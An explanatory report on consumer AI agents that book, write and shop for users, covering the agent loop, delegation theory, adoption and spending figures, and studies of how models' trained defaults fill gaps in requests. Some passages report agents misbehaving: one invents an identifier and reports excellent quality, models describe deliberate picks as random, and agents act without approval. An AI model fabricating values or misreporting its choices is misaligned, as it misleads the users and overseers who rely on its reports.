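# AI agents that schedule, write and buy for their users: how the model's own defaults shape what they do

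## What does it mean for a language model to act on someone's behalf?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a calendar, a mailbox or an online shop, so its output can change something outside the conversation. If a user asks how to invite a colleague to lunch, a chatbot without tools gives advice, while an agent can send the invitation.

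Software agents are an old idea, but *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) identifies two advances that set current ones apart. Current agents accept requests in ordinary language, while earlier ones mostly took well-structured inputs. They can also operate a wide range of tools, including a web browser, which they can use to buy things.

Ordinary language lets people leave things out. Take the request "arrange lunch with Priya next week and bring a small gift". A colleague would find nothing odd in it, yet nobody could carry it out as it stands. At least seven points are open:

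| Left open | What could settle it, if the agent has access to it |
|---|---|
| Day | The user's calendar, and Priya's if she shares it |
| Hour | The calendars again; when the two have met before |
| Length | Earlier lunches in the calendar |
| Place | Past bookings, office addresses, a note that Priya is vegetarian |
| Tone of the invitation | Earlier messages between the two |
| Gift | The occasion, if there is one; anything on file about Priya's tastes |
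| Price | Past presents, or a spending limit |

Even "bring" needs interpretation. An agent cannot carry a parcel to a restaurant, so the sensible reading is that it should order something that reaches the user before the lunch, which has no date yet.

An agent can look up some of these points. Only the user knows others, such as how much money still counts as "small", and even the user may not know until someone proposes a figure. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly distinguishes gaps that an agent can close by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. A request is underspecified if it leaves out, or leaves ambiguous, something the agent must decide in order to act. To delegate is to hand over a task together with the authority to carry it out, and whoever delegates this lunch in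 practice hands over every decision in the table that the context does not settle.

### The agent loop

A model does not run by itself. Software around it supplies its input, carries out its commands and enforces limits. Engineers call this software the harness; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word "scaffolding" for much the same thing. The harness runs a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, but nothing in it is peculiar to programming. For the lunch it would go roughly like this:

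1. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model receives at that moment: the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any stored notes about the user, and the request.
2. The harness sends the context to the model, which produces its output in small pieces of text called tokens.
3. The output is either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured command for the harness to carry out. The first one here is probably a command to read next week's calendar.
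4. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the context: the user is free from noon on Tuesday and Thursday.
5. The harness sends the longer context back to the model. The next output might be a search for restaurants, then an invitation, then an order for a gift, each with its own result.
6. The loop ends when the output contains no tool call, only a message. That may be a report that lunch is on Thursday, or a question.

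A language model only produces text, so when an agent "sends an invitation", other software does the sending. The model writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that gives the name of a command followed by values for its parameters. Google's guide for programmers, *Function calling with the Gemini API*, leaves the execution entirely to the programmer's own application.

One example in that guide is a command for scheduling a meeting, which requires attendees, a date, a time and a topic. The date must be a single calendar date, so "next week" has to become a specific day, such as Thursday, before the model can make the call, whether or not a person chose that day. In another example, a user asks to turn the lights down "to a romantic level", and the model's tool call sets a warm colour and a brightness of 25 out of 100, a reasonable number that the user never gave. Anthropic's *Tool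 use with Claude* describes a starker case, in which a user asks for the weather without naming a place and the model may fill in New York.

Google's scheduling command has no blanks for length or place. If the model had only this command, the calendar program would apply its own standard length, and the invitation would name no restaurant unless the model happened to put one under "topic". The model therefore never gets to fill some of the gaps in a request, because the tool's designer has already filled them or left them permanently open.

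The harness can also block an action. In Anthropic's example, a user lets the agent read a calendar freely but requires an approval step, a pause for the user's consent, before it sends anyone an invitation. The harness might also contain an instruction to flag any expense above a hundred dollars. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* says that the model chooses which actions to try and the harness controls whether they happen. It also says that a new model gives only a different flavour of the same system, while a new harness gives a different system. That may be right for an engineer, but it understates how much the model matters to the user, who has to live with a different restaurant, a different present and a differently worded note to Priya if another model in the same harness produces them.

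### Parameters and context

On each pass through the loop, the model's output depends on its context and its parameters, the numbers set during training. The output is usually also partly random, because the software samples each token from a range of likely ones.

The user's sentence is often a small part of the context. Bolin explains that in Codex, the harness puts permission rules and a description of the working environment before the user's message. Each item also has a role that determines how much weight it should have, with system first, then developer, then user, then the model's own earlier messages. A company that runs a lunch-booking agent can therefore set instructions that rank above its customer's, including one to favour restaurants that pay it a commission. Codex also resends the whole history on every pass, because nothing else carries the earlier steps forward. The context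 window limits how much text the model can handle at once, so when a long conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. That version might leave out an early remark, such as that Priya can't stand lilies.

A model's parameters come from training, and engineers don't enter them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a model as a network of simple processing units in layers, with a number (a "weight") for the strength of each connection. The model processes an example, and if it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. The resulting "base model" reflects, among many other things, what people tend to write in lunch invitations.

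In post-training, developers then train the base model further on chosen examples of good responses. They also apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, often on the basis of human judgements. Much of a model's manner comes from this stage. If the people who judged the outputs preferred warm, slightly effusive messages, the model will tend to write that way, even to Priya, whom the user has known for twenty years and normally invites in four words.

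A model's parameters stay fixed while the agent works, and they are normally the same for everyone who uses that model. Anything specific to the user or the task, such as which days the user is free for lunch, has to come from the context. If the context settles a choice, for example because only Thursday is free, a competent model follows it. If the context leaves the choice open, the model still produces an output, and its defaults, the tendencies that training left in the parameters, shape that output.

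### The contrast with a standing order

Machines have long acted on people's behalf without exercising judgement. A standing order, for example, instructs a bank to pay a fixed sum to a named account on set dates. The bank's computer makes the payments unsupervised, and hardly anyone worries about this, because the customer specified every payment beforehand. If the wrong amount goes out, someone can find the line where the mistake is. An agent, as Anthropic defines it, works out for itself how to achieve what the user wants instead of following a fixed script.

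Ordinary software also has defaults. A calendar program may make every meeting an hour long, but that default covers a single choice, a programmer picked it, the manual probably mentions it, and the user can change it in the settings. A language model has defaults for nearly anything a request might leave open, down to whether a note ends with an exclamation mark. No one wrote down its default for a small gift, for example, and no settings page lists it. The developers themselves could find it only by running the model many times and counting the results.

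Rule-based software tends to stop when information is missing. A booking form with an empty date field produces an error message, so the user learns that there was a decision to make. If an agent fills in the date itself, the user gets no such signal unless the agent's output mentions the choice.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists have studied delegation between people for decades as the principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts for a principal whose aims or information differ from the agent's. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave the standard definition of an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service on their behalf and delegate some decision-making authority to that person. They argued that if both sides pursue their own advantage, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always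 act in the principal's best interests. They were writing about company managers who spend shareholders' money, but they thought the problem existed in all cooperative effort.

They also itemised what it costs:

agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to watch and constrain the agent. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct or to promise compensation. The residual loss is the money value of the remaining difference between the agent's decisions and the ones that would have served the principal best. A human assistant who books the restaurant nearest their own flat causes a residual loss. The employer can reduce it by checking the bookings, but the time spent checking is a monitoring cost.

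An assistant can serve its user badly even when it has no preferences of its own. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe AI agents as bringing this new form of the problem, which arises because people cannot fully state their preferences. They imagine a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent does as asked and buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would never have bought.

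Suppose, for illustration, that on each of the seven open points in the lunch request, an agent independently has an 80 percent chance of choosing what the user would have chosen. The chance of matching on all seven is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21 percent. At 95 percent per point, it is about 70 percent. Most mismatches will be harmless, since few people mind whether lunch starts at 12:30 or 12:45. But the agent would depart from the user's wishes this often even if it were perfectly loyal.

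A loyal human assistant can also buy the wrong present, but the human has shared background to draw on and a reason to be careful. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reviews the usual remedies for agency problems and doubts that they carry over to AI. Financial rewards may not change how a model pursues a goal, monitoring may fail against an agent that works at great speed and scale, and it is unclear how anyone would impose a fine or social disapproval on a program. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) adds that agency law disciplines human agents by making them liable when they misbehave, which is one reason not to treat a software agent as equivalent to a human one. The user and the agent also each have information the other lacks. The agent may have read forty restaurant pages that the user will never open, while the user knows that Priya has just changed jobs and would rather not talk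 about it near the office.

Training is a second source of divergence. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats a poorly or incompletely defined developer objective as a principal-agent problem. The effusive invitation is an example, because the user didn't specify a tone and the developers' rewards had already favoured one. Interests can still matter when the agent is a model, since those of other people, such as the developer or the company that runs the service, can shape its behaviour through training or through the operator's instructions in the context. The lunch can go wrong whether or not the model has interests of its own.

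### Two senses of "absorb"

Users may come to treat an agent's wording, opinions and choices as their own. For example, an agent might choose a restaurant and write Priya a bright lunch invitation under the user's name. Priya reads it as the user's, and if she replies in the same tone, the user may keep it up. The restaurant becomes their usual place for lunch, and a year later the user may sincerely recommend it.

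Users may also have to pay for what an agent does. Suppose an agent buys a $70 candle as a gift for a Thursday lunch, but the candle arrives on Friday and the shop does not take returns. The user bears the loss unless the shop, the agent's operator or the card company covers it. The user may also adopt the agent's choice as their own, for example by deciding that the candle was a good idea and buying another for the next birthday.

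## What do people have agents do today?

By December 2026, several large companies offered consumers an agent that could do much of the work of arranging the lunch with Priya: read the calendar, book the table, write the invitation and pay for the present. The products differ in which accounts they can access and how much they do before the user agrees to anything.

### The main consumer agents

Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent runs on its own computer in the cloud, so it can keep working after the user closes the app. The user decides which services to connect, and can let Muse read email without letting it send any. Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks* lists Google Workspace, OpenTable, Ticketmaster, Instagram and WhatsApp among the services Muse works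 with. KPBS's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) reports that one of Muse's first questions to a new user is whether to connect email and calendar.

Without being prompted, Muse makes suggestions and acts on details the user mentioned only once. In one of Meta's examples, it recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending invitations to a dinner party. It plans meals and organises the day without asking, but Meta has it check with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A second program on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

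In September, OpenAI released personal agents called dots to subscribers of its Pro plan. According to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Plus subscribers worldwide got them on 2 December. A dot uses the apps its user has connected to ChatGPT, from a catalogue of more than 4,000. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports, based on OpenAI's help pages, that a dot may read connected sources and save private notes when nobody has asked it for anything. The tools it has for this cannot send messages, change content in the connected apps or control a browser. Users can write rules that give their dot more or less freedom in other situations, but no rule lifts these limits.

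Once the user assigns a task, the dot can operate a browser and a computer in the cloud. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request after the user approves.

A dot also builds a memory from the connected apps. At launch, users could not view or edit individual memories, and disconnecting an app did not erase what the dot had already saved. If a dot kept booking Italian restaurants for lunches with Priya, the user could not look in its memory to see whether a stored note was the reason.

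OpenAI later added payment through ChatGPT Wallet, which it began rolling out to a limited group of Pro subscribers in the United States on 13 November and extended to American Plus subscribers on 2 December (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user saves a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real one. Tom's Guide, in *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, warns that a dot can also make approved purchases with cards the user has saved on shops' own websites.

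Grok Bot, made by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX), is mainly for work. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), the bots sign into the tools and inboxes people already use, finish whole jobs, and come back only when something needs approval. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk's answer to Claude Cowork* describes a sales bot that drafts emails in the user's voice and submits them for approval before sending. Another bot processes invoices as they arrive in Gmail.

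Google's offering is narrower, closer to a checkout inside a chatbot than to an agent that runs errands. Media News' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* reports that since 4 November Google has been introducing purchases in its Gemini app and the AI Mode of its search engine, starting in Canada with a list of participating shops. Customers pay through Google Pay with details already in Google Wallet.

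Instinct is a shopping agent. COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports that the payment company Stripe lets some American users give Instinct a budget in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. For each purchase, Stripe's wallet, Link, creates a single-use card number. Muse and Grok can also pay through Link.

Most of these companies ask for the user's approval just before the agent sends or pays, though users have reported agents that acted without it. The Wallet's approval screen shows the merchant, the items, the total and the card, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet*. A user approving a candle therefore doesn't see the other presents that the agent considered and rejected.

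Companies have also begun to loosen the approval step. Walmart announced in October that its customers would approve each purchase by default but could let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. OpenAI plans rules for spending limits, product categories and time periods. With a $50 limit in place, the user may first see the candle when it arrives, after the agent has already chosen it over flowers or chocolate and bought it.

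### What people ask for

The largest study of how people use such agents predates all of these products. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed the use of Comet, a web browser from Perplexity with a built-in agent. The agent can schedule meetings, send emails, book flights and make purchases.

The researchers used three sets of data on people who used Comet on a desktop computer between 9 July and 22 October 2025. They measured overall rates of adoption and use from anonymised records of every user, which covered millions of people and hundreds of millions of queries. They sorted a random sample of 100,000 users by occupation to see who the users were. They also took a separate random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent, and sorted all their agentic queries into topics, subtopics and 90 kinds of task. An agentic query is a request for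 the agent to carry out a task on a website, not just to answer a question.

| Topic | Share of agentic queries | Largest subtopics, as a share of all agentic queries |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and workflow | 36% | Document and form editing 8%, account management 7% |
| Learning and research | 21% | Courses 13%, research 8% |
| Media and entertainment | 16% | Social media and messaging 7% |
| Shopping and commerce | 10% | Shopping for goods 9% |
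| Travel, careers and everything else | about 17% | None listed above 5% |

Productivity and learning together made up 57 percent of the queries. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9 percent. Requests like the lunch with Priya were a small part of the total. The study has categories for email management and calendar management, which include tasks such as sending emails and checking availability, but neither is among the subtopics it lists above 5 percent. Shopping for goods made up 9 percent of queries, including 6 percent for searching for and filtering products.

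People used the agent for private purposes in 55 percent of queries, for work in 30 percent and for education in 16 percent. The users were not representative of the public. On Comet's first day, Perplexity offered it to subscribers paying $200 a month and to some people on a waiting list. These early users were twice as likely to use the agent as those who joined when it opened to everyone in October, and they made nine times as many agentic queries on average. Use was higher in countries with higher income per person and more average years of schooling. People in digital technology were the largest occupational group, with 28 percent of the agent's users. Together with people in academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship, they made up more than 70 percent.

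Users mostly stayed within the same topic from one query to the next, but over the whole period the mix moved away from travel and media and towards productivity, learning and careers. Yang and colleagues describe this as a shift towards more cognitively demanding subjects. Users may have started with simple tasks, such as hotel searches, and moved on to harder ones. But the timing of the study could also explain a good part of the change, because it ran from July to October, when holidays end and university terms begin, and Perplexity opened Comet to students worldwide in early September.

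The 57 percent describes early users of one desktop browser in 2025, and Muse's users, who numbered more than 10 million by November 2026, probably have different habits. An agent that sits beside the open page in a browser probably gets different requests than one people message on WhatsApp. Perplexity also began replacing its agent with a more capable version the day after the data end. Five of the six researchers worked at Perplexity, and only the company can see the raw queries.

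Newer figures point that way but cover much less ground. Perez reports in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that shopping with AI assistance has become a top activity on Muse. Inc. Russia (2026) reports from Stripe's data that travel made up more than 40 percent of what agents spent through Link in one week of mid-November, and goods about a third. More than half of the people who had bought something through an agent did so again. These figures don't cover scheduling or email. The recent numbers may be nearly all about shopping because card companies have a record of every purchase an agent makes with a card, but not of the invitations it handles.

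### How much agents buy

Reports on AI shopping often mix up different quantities. *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026), by Forter, a company that sells fraud prevention to online shops, separates three of them. An agentic order is one that an agent placed itself. AI-referred traffic consists of people who click through to a shop from an AI assistant. AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part. If someone asks a chatbot for gift ideas, follows its link and buys a candle on the shop's site, that counts as AI-referred traffic and an AI-influenced sale, but not as an agentic order.

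AI agents placed few orders even at the busiest time of the year. The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026) cites Stripe's figure of about $20 million in agent orders through Link between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, compares this with the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same period in 2025, which works out to one dollar in 2,000. The comparison is rough because it mixes two years and because, as Stripe's chief economist Ernie Tedeschi notes, Link carries only a portion of the agent purchases that Stripe handles. Still, the true share would have to be 20 times higher than this estimate to reach one percent.

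The growth rates look far more impressive. Tedeschi reported that daily agent spending through Link rose nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November. Forter counted 197 times as many agentic orders over the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday as in the 2025 season, but the multiple is hard to interpret because Forter doesn't give the number of orders. If there were 100 orders in 2025, there would have been 19,700 in 2026, which a large retailer might not notice. Neither Muse nor dots existed in 2025, and Muse placed 53 percent of the agentic orders on Forter's network in the last full week of November 2026. Grok placed 19 percent, ChatGPT 18 percent and Instinct 6 percent.

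On Black Friday, agent spending through Link was 95 percent higher than on the Friday before, and a third of the people shopping through agents that day had never done so before. But COINTURK also cites figures from the software company Adobe showing that all American online retail spending more than tripled between the same two Fridays, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion, so agents' share of spending probably fell that day. The comparison is slightly skewed against agents because much of their spending is on travel, which people have less reason to buy on Black Friday.

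Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, found that agents placed orders at 55 percent of the retailers it studied but accounted for well under one percent of purchases. Individual companies also report that agents place a small share of orders. At Uber, about 500 of some 320 million rides and orders in the last week of October came through AI agents.

Estimates of the average agentic order differ. Forter puts it at $218, against $98 for purchases that people made directly. iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain & Company attributes to agents 0.4 percent of online transactions worldwide and 0.2 percent of their value, which would make the average agentic order half the usual size. Both could be right about their own data. The agentic orders Forter counts include some travel, at an average of $509 an order, and its customers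 are not a representative sample of the world's shops. Neither figure shows whether using an agent changes how much a person spends.

The headline figures for visits and influence are much larger. AI tools sent over 150 percent more visits to retail sites on Thanksgiving Day than a year earlier, according to Adobe data in Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). These visitors also seem readier to buy. PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) reports Adobe's finding that they brought in 126 percent more revenue per visit than others on Black Friday. Yet AI assistants supplied less than one percent of retailers' visitors in Bain's analysis of web traffic, reported in Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026).

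The broadest measure comes from Salesforce, which sells software to retailers. Sostav's *Шопинг-агенты тратят на покупки больше людей* reports the company's estimate that AI influenced 23 percent of holiday orders. This is compatible with Accertify's number, because a purchase can count as influenced even if the shopper did all the choosing and paying. The analyst Andrew Lipsman told Marketplace that most people use AI to find products and track prices, then place the order themselves.

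All the companies that supply these counts have a commercial interest in agents. Stripe runs a wallet for agents. Forter works with OpenAI on recognising agents' purchases and advises shops not to block agents along with other bots. Such companies benefit from reporting large growth multiples and have less reason to publish a small total, so Stripe's $20 million deserves more weight than any of the growth rates.

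### What people say they would allow

Surveys also show that more people use AI for shopping advice than trust it to make purchases. In a survey Visa published in October 2026, 54 percent of American adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, up from 47 percent a year before, but only 23 percent trusted generative AI to handle transactions for them. Visa has a stake in the results, which also showed that 61 percent would trust Visa to secure a payment made with AI.

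Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports a survey by Okta, which sells login and identity software, on whether people would let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. Thirty-one percent thought it likely, 67 percent thought it unlikely, and 41 percent of the whole sample ruled it out. Among early adopters, 62 percent were willing. The people who use agents now are the least inclined to check them, so the general public may come to use agents differently from what the product figures show.

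Fewer people have let an agent shop for them than say they would. In Accertify's survey, 8 percent of consumers had ever let an agent buy something for them, and 73 percent were not ready to give one their card details. Plans stated before a holiday are also weak evidence of what people will do. The National Retail Federation found that 59 percent of consumers planned to use AI for their winter shopping, but that could include asking a single question about a product.

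People are especially wary about gifts. The marketing company Zeta found in November that only 9 percent would let AI buy presents they hadn't checked, so most would presumably want a look at Priya's candle. They have some reason for caution. Visa had 22 agents make 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance, and only 57 percent of the trips ended in a purchase or even a suggestion that suited the shopper. Many of the agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or did not ask the right questions, such as whether the television had to work with a games console.

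## How do a model's parameters decide what the request leaves open?

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Write θ for the model's parameters, x for the context, and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of an output y. The probability of the whole output is a product:

p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) × p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p_θ(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the context and the tokens before it. The same formula applies to a poem and a tool call, because both are strings of tokens. When a model writing a calendar command reaches the start time, it assigns a probability to every time of day, whether or not anyone has mentioned one.

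For the lunch with Priya, take a command called "create event" that, unlike Google's, has blanks for length and place. The model has already read the calendar and searched for restaurants. It might then write this call:

| Argument | Value | From the user | From tool results | From model defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Lunch with Priya | "lunch", "Priya" | Nothing | The plain wording |
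| Guest | Priya's work address | "Priya" | Two addresses in the contacts | Work over private |
| Date | Thursday 10 December | "next week" | Tuesday and Thursday are free | Thursday over Tuesday |
| Start | 12:30 | "lunch" | Free from noon | Half past twelve over noon or one |
| Length | 60 minutes | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |
| Place | An Italian restaurant near the office | Nothing | Twenty restaurants | The search terms and the pick |
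| Message | "Can't wait to catch up!" | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |

The model picked the restaurant from search results, but it also wrote the search terms, so its defaults had already shaped the list. Earlier tokens also constrain later ones. Once the model has written "Thursday" in the call, it is unlikely to pick a restaurant listed as closed on Thursdays, even if it was almost as likely to choose another day.

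A setting called temperature controls how the software picks from the probabilities. At temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. If Thursday has a probability of 55 percent and Tuesday 45, about 55 of 100 such lunches fall on a Thursday at temperature 1, and all 100 do at 0. Removing the randomness therefore leaves the default in place and can make the model follow a slight preference every time.

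The tool's designer also marks each blank as required or optional. For example, a weather command in Anthropic's *Define tools* requires a location but not a unit of temperature. Some software blocks any token that would break the required format, which guarantees that the date field contains a date, but not the right one. The model can also ask the user a question instead of filling a blank. Asking is another output with its own probability, and Anthropic notes that its Opus models are much more likely to ask than its Sonnet models.

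*UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, accepts a blank filled with a reasonable default or a correct inference from the context, and counts an invented value or a silent assumption as a failure. These distinctions matter to the user, but the same process produces all of these values, and an invented one can look as neat as a correct one. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent that was asked about faults at a bonding station. The agent made up a plausible identifier for the station, the database found no records under it, and the agent reported that quality was excellent. In a controlled experiment with 72 tool calls whose blanks accepted any text, the model made up 43 percent of the identifiers.

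### Separating the parameters from the context

Researchers can test what the parameters contribute by comparing how much several models' choices differ in the same context with how much one model's choices change across contexts.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave each model a description of a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 American airports, then asked how likely the traveller was to choose each airport on the list as a destination. They compared pairs of answer sets using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

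| What changed | What stayed fixed | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Llama model (8, 70 or 405 billion parameters) | The context | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Whether the prompt described the traveller at all | The model | 0.13 |
| The traveller's education | The model | 0.26 |
| A regional airport or a hub | The model | 0.31 |
| The traveller's age | The model | 0.33 |

Any two of the Llama models agreed on the most likely destination for only 5 to 30 percent of the travellers. Repeated runs of the same model mostly gave the same top destinations, so the disagreement between models isn't explained by chance.

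Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the prompt, but their results support a weaker claim. The gap between the two larger Llama models is 0.36, which is statistically indistinguishable from the effect of the traveller's age. For two other model families, Qwen and Mistral, they used a single departure airport and found divergences of 0.14 to 0.28 between sizes, well within the range that changes to the prompt produced. With a single airport, Llama's range also falls, to 0.17 to 0.33. A fairer summary is that swapping the model changes the answer about as much as telling it the traveller's age, even though only the age is a reason to suggest a different destination.

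The researchers also tested the models on 300 restaurants in Indianapolis. The models gave about half of the probability to their top ten, and favoured national chains such as Starbucks, Chipotle and Subway. An agent with no other information might choose a Subway for Priya. All nine models in the study had openly available parameters, and they only stated probabilities, without having to book anything.

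Context can also change a choice substantially. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) had models choose between a premium product and a plainer one, and varied how the purchase was described. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate of premium choices by 248 percent. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36 percent. With neutral wording the models already leaned towards premium, and most of the gap arose because practical cues made them choose it less often. If that holds for presents, the word "gift" may do little to make an agent spend less.

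### Identical goods under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, ICLR 2026) is the fullest study of a single kind of default, trust in names. The researchers tested 12 models from six providers, hypothesising that models favour some sources over others regardless of what the sources offer. "Preference" here means only a tendency to choose.

The researchers measured models' preferences between sources in two ways. In the direct test, a model ranked two names, such as two newspapers. In the indirect test, it chose between two items with equivalent content, and the researchers varied only the name attached to each. For news and research papers, the items were two versions of the same text. For shops, they were the same product with the same price and description, supposedly sold by two of 70 online retailers. A source's score was the share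 of its comparisons that it won.

How often the models chose a name depended on what was on offer. They chose BestBuy, an American electronics chain, in 97 percent of its comparisons when the product was electronic and 51 percent when it was a grocery item. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96 percent of comparisons for medical papers and 19 percent for papers on computer vision. An informed person would choose in roughly the same way, and a shop's reputation is some evidence of how it handles returns and late parcels. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether such preferences are desirable. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick the option it rates most likely even when the difference is slight, so BestBuy could have won nearly every pairing by only a small margin.

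Such a swing was not typical. In the indirect test, the standard deviation of the shops' scores was about 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1-Mini and 20 for Phi-4, but no more than about 6 for any of the other ten models. The scores did not vary at all for two of the smallest models. Preferences among news sources were stronger and more widespread than preferences among shops.

Models' stated preferences were a poor guide to their choices, so finding out how an agent will pick a shop requires observing it choose. When asked about shops directly, Ministral-8B ranked them sharply, with a standard deviation of 29 points. When it had to choose between products, the standard deviation was 0.4, so the shops' names hardly mattered. GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked, but those with more followers when choosing articles.

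Khan and colleagues then had models choose among real news articles, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article for each of 3,855 events. The choices changed noticeably when the researchers hid the sources or swapped the labels. Models chose right-leaning articles more often when these carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models not to be swayed by preconceived notions about news sources had little effect, and sometimes the skew towards left-leaning and centrist articles grew.

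Instructions worked better when they named something to look for. In a separate test with real offers from Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48 percent of the time without guidance and 70 percent when told to decide by price. When told to decide by delivery speed, it chose the fastest seller 69 percent of the time, up from 54 percent. A user who wants a cheap candle is therefore better off asking for one than asking the agent to be impartial, though the model still missed the cheapest seller 30 percent of the time when told to decide by price.

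The models in this study were small or old. Ten had between 1 and 15 billion parameters, all openly available, and the other two were the small versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The larger models tended to have stronger preferences, so today's much larger models might have even stronger ones, but the study doesn't establish this.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, later found related behaviour in stronger models. They asked each model which leisure activities it preferred. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models picked their stated preferences more often than chance would predict, even when they had access to a clock that they could have used to choose randomly. The models mostly described the pick as random, sometimes when a summary of their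 reasoning showed a deliberate choice. A user who writes "any restaurant will do" may therefore get the model's default choice, presented as a random one.

In another test by Betley and colleagues, programming agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labeled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher marks to answers labeled with the names of more capable models. Asking for fair ratings removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers built the tasks specifically for these tests, and many of the biases were small. They warn against using the results to rank companies, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude models.

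### Where the defaults come from

If most lunches in the pretraining text last an hour, an hour becomes the likeliest value for a blank that nothing else settles. Post-training then shifts the probabilities towards outputs that human raters favour. In a common method, developers also penalise the model for drifting too far from where it started, and the ideal result of that trade-off has a simple form:

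p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here r is the reward for an output and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 30 percent of a model's invitations had an exclamation mark before post-training, and that raters liked those a little more, so that the extra reward for an exclamation mark, divided by β, was 2. The odds of an exclamation mark would rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the share of invitations with one would rise from 30 to 76 percent. Written rules have the same effect if another model scores the outputs against them.

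The formula also applies to choices raters don't care about. If Tuesday and Thursday earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as they were after pretraining. In practice, training only approximates this result, and changing one habit can also change others.

There is little evidence about which stage of training produces a particular default. Khan and colleagues compared two models built from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with different post-training. Across a set of news outlets, the scores from Meta's own version had a standard deviation of 19 points, compared with 4 for the version trained on outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Post-training can therefore create or weaken a preference. The researchers also checked whether the models favoured outlets whose names often appear in web text alongside the phrase "journalistic standards", and found that they didn't.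 Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often but ranked high. Word counts alone therefore don't explain the rankings, and Khan and colleagues leave the cause open.

Pretraining probably explains some of what different developers' models have in common. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. The Llama models' disagreement about airports is consistent with this, because models can share a broad ranking of good and bad outcomes and still differ over which of 300 airports comes first.

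### Are these preferences stable?

Mazeika and colleagues made a much larger claim than that models have habits. They argued that models have coherent value systems. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They then fitted a model from psychology in which each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, with an average μ and a variance σ²:

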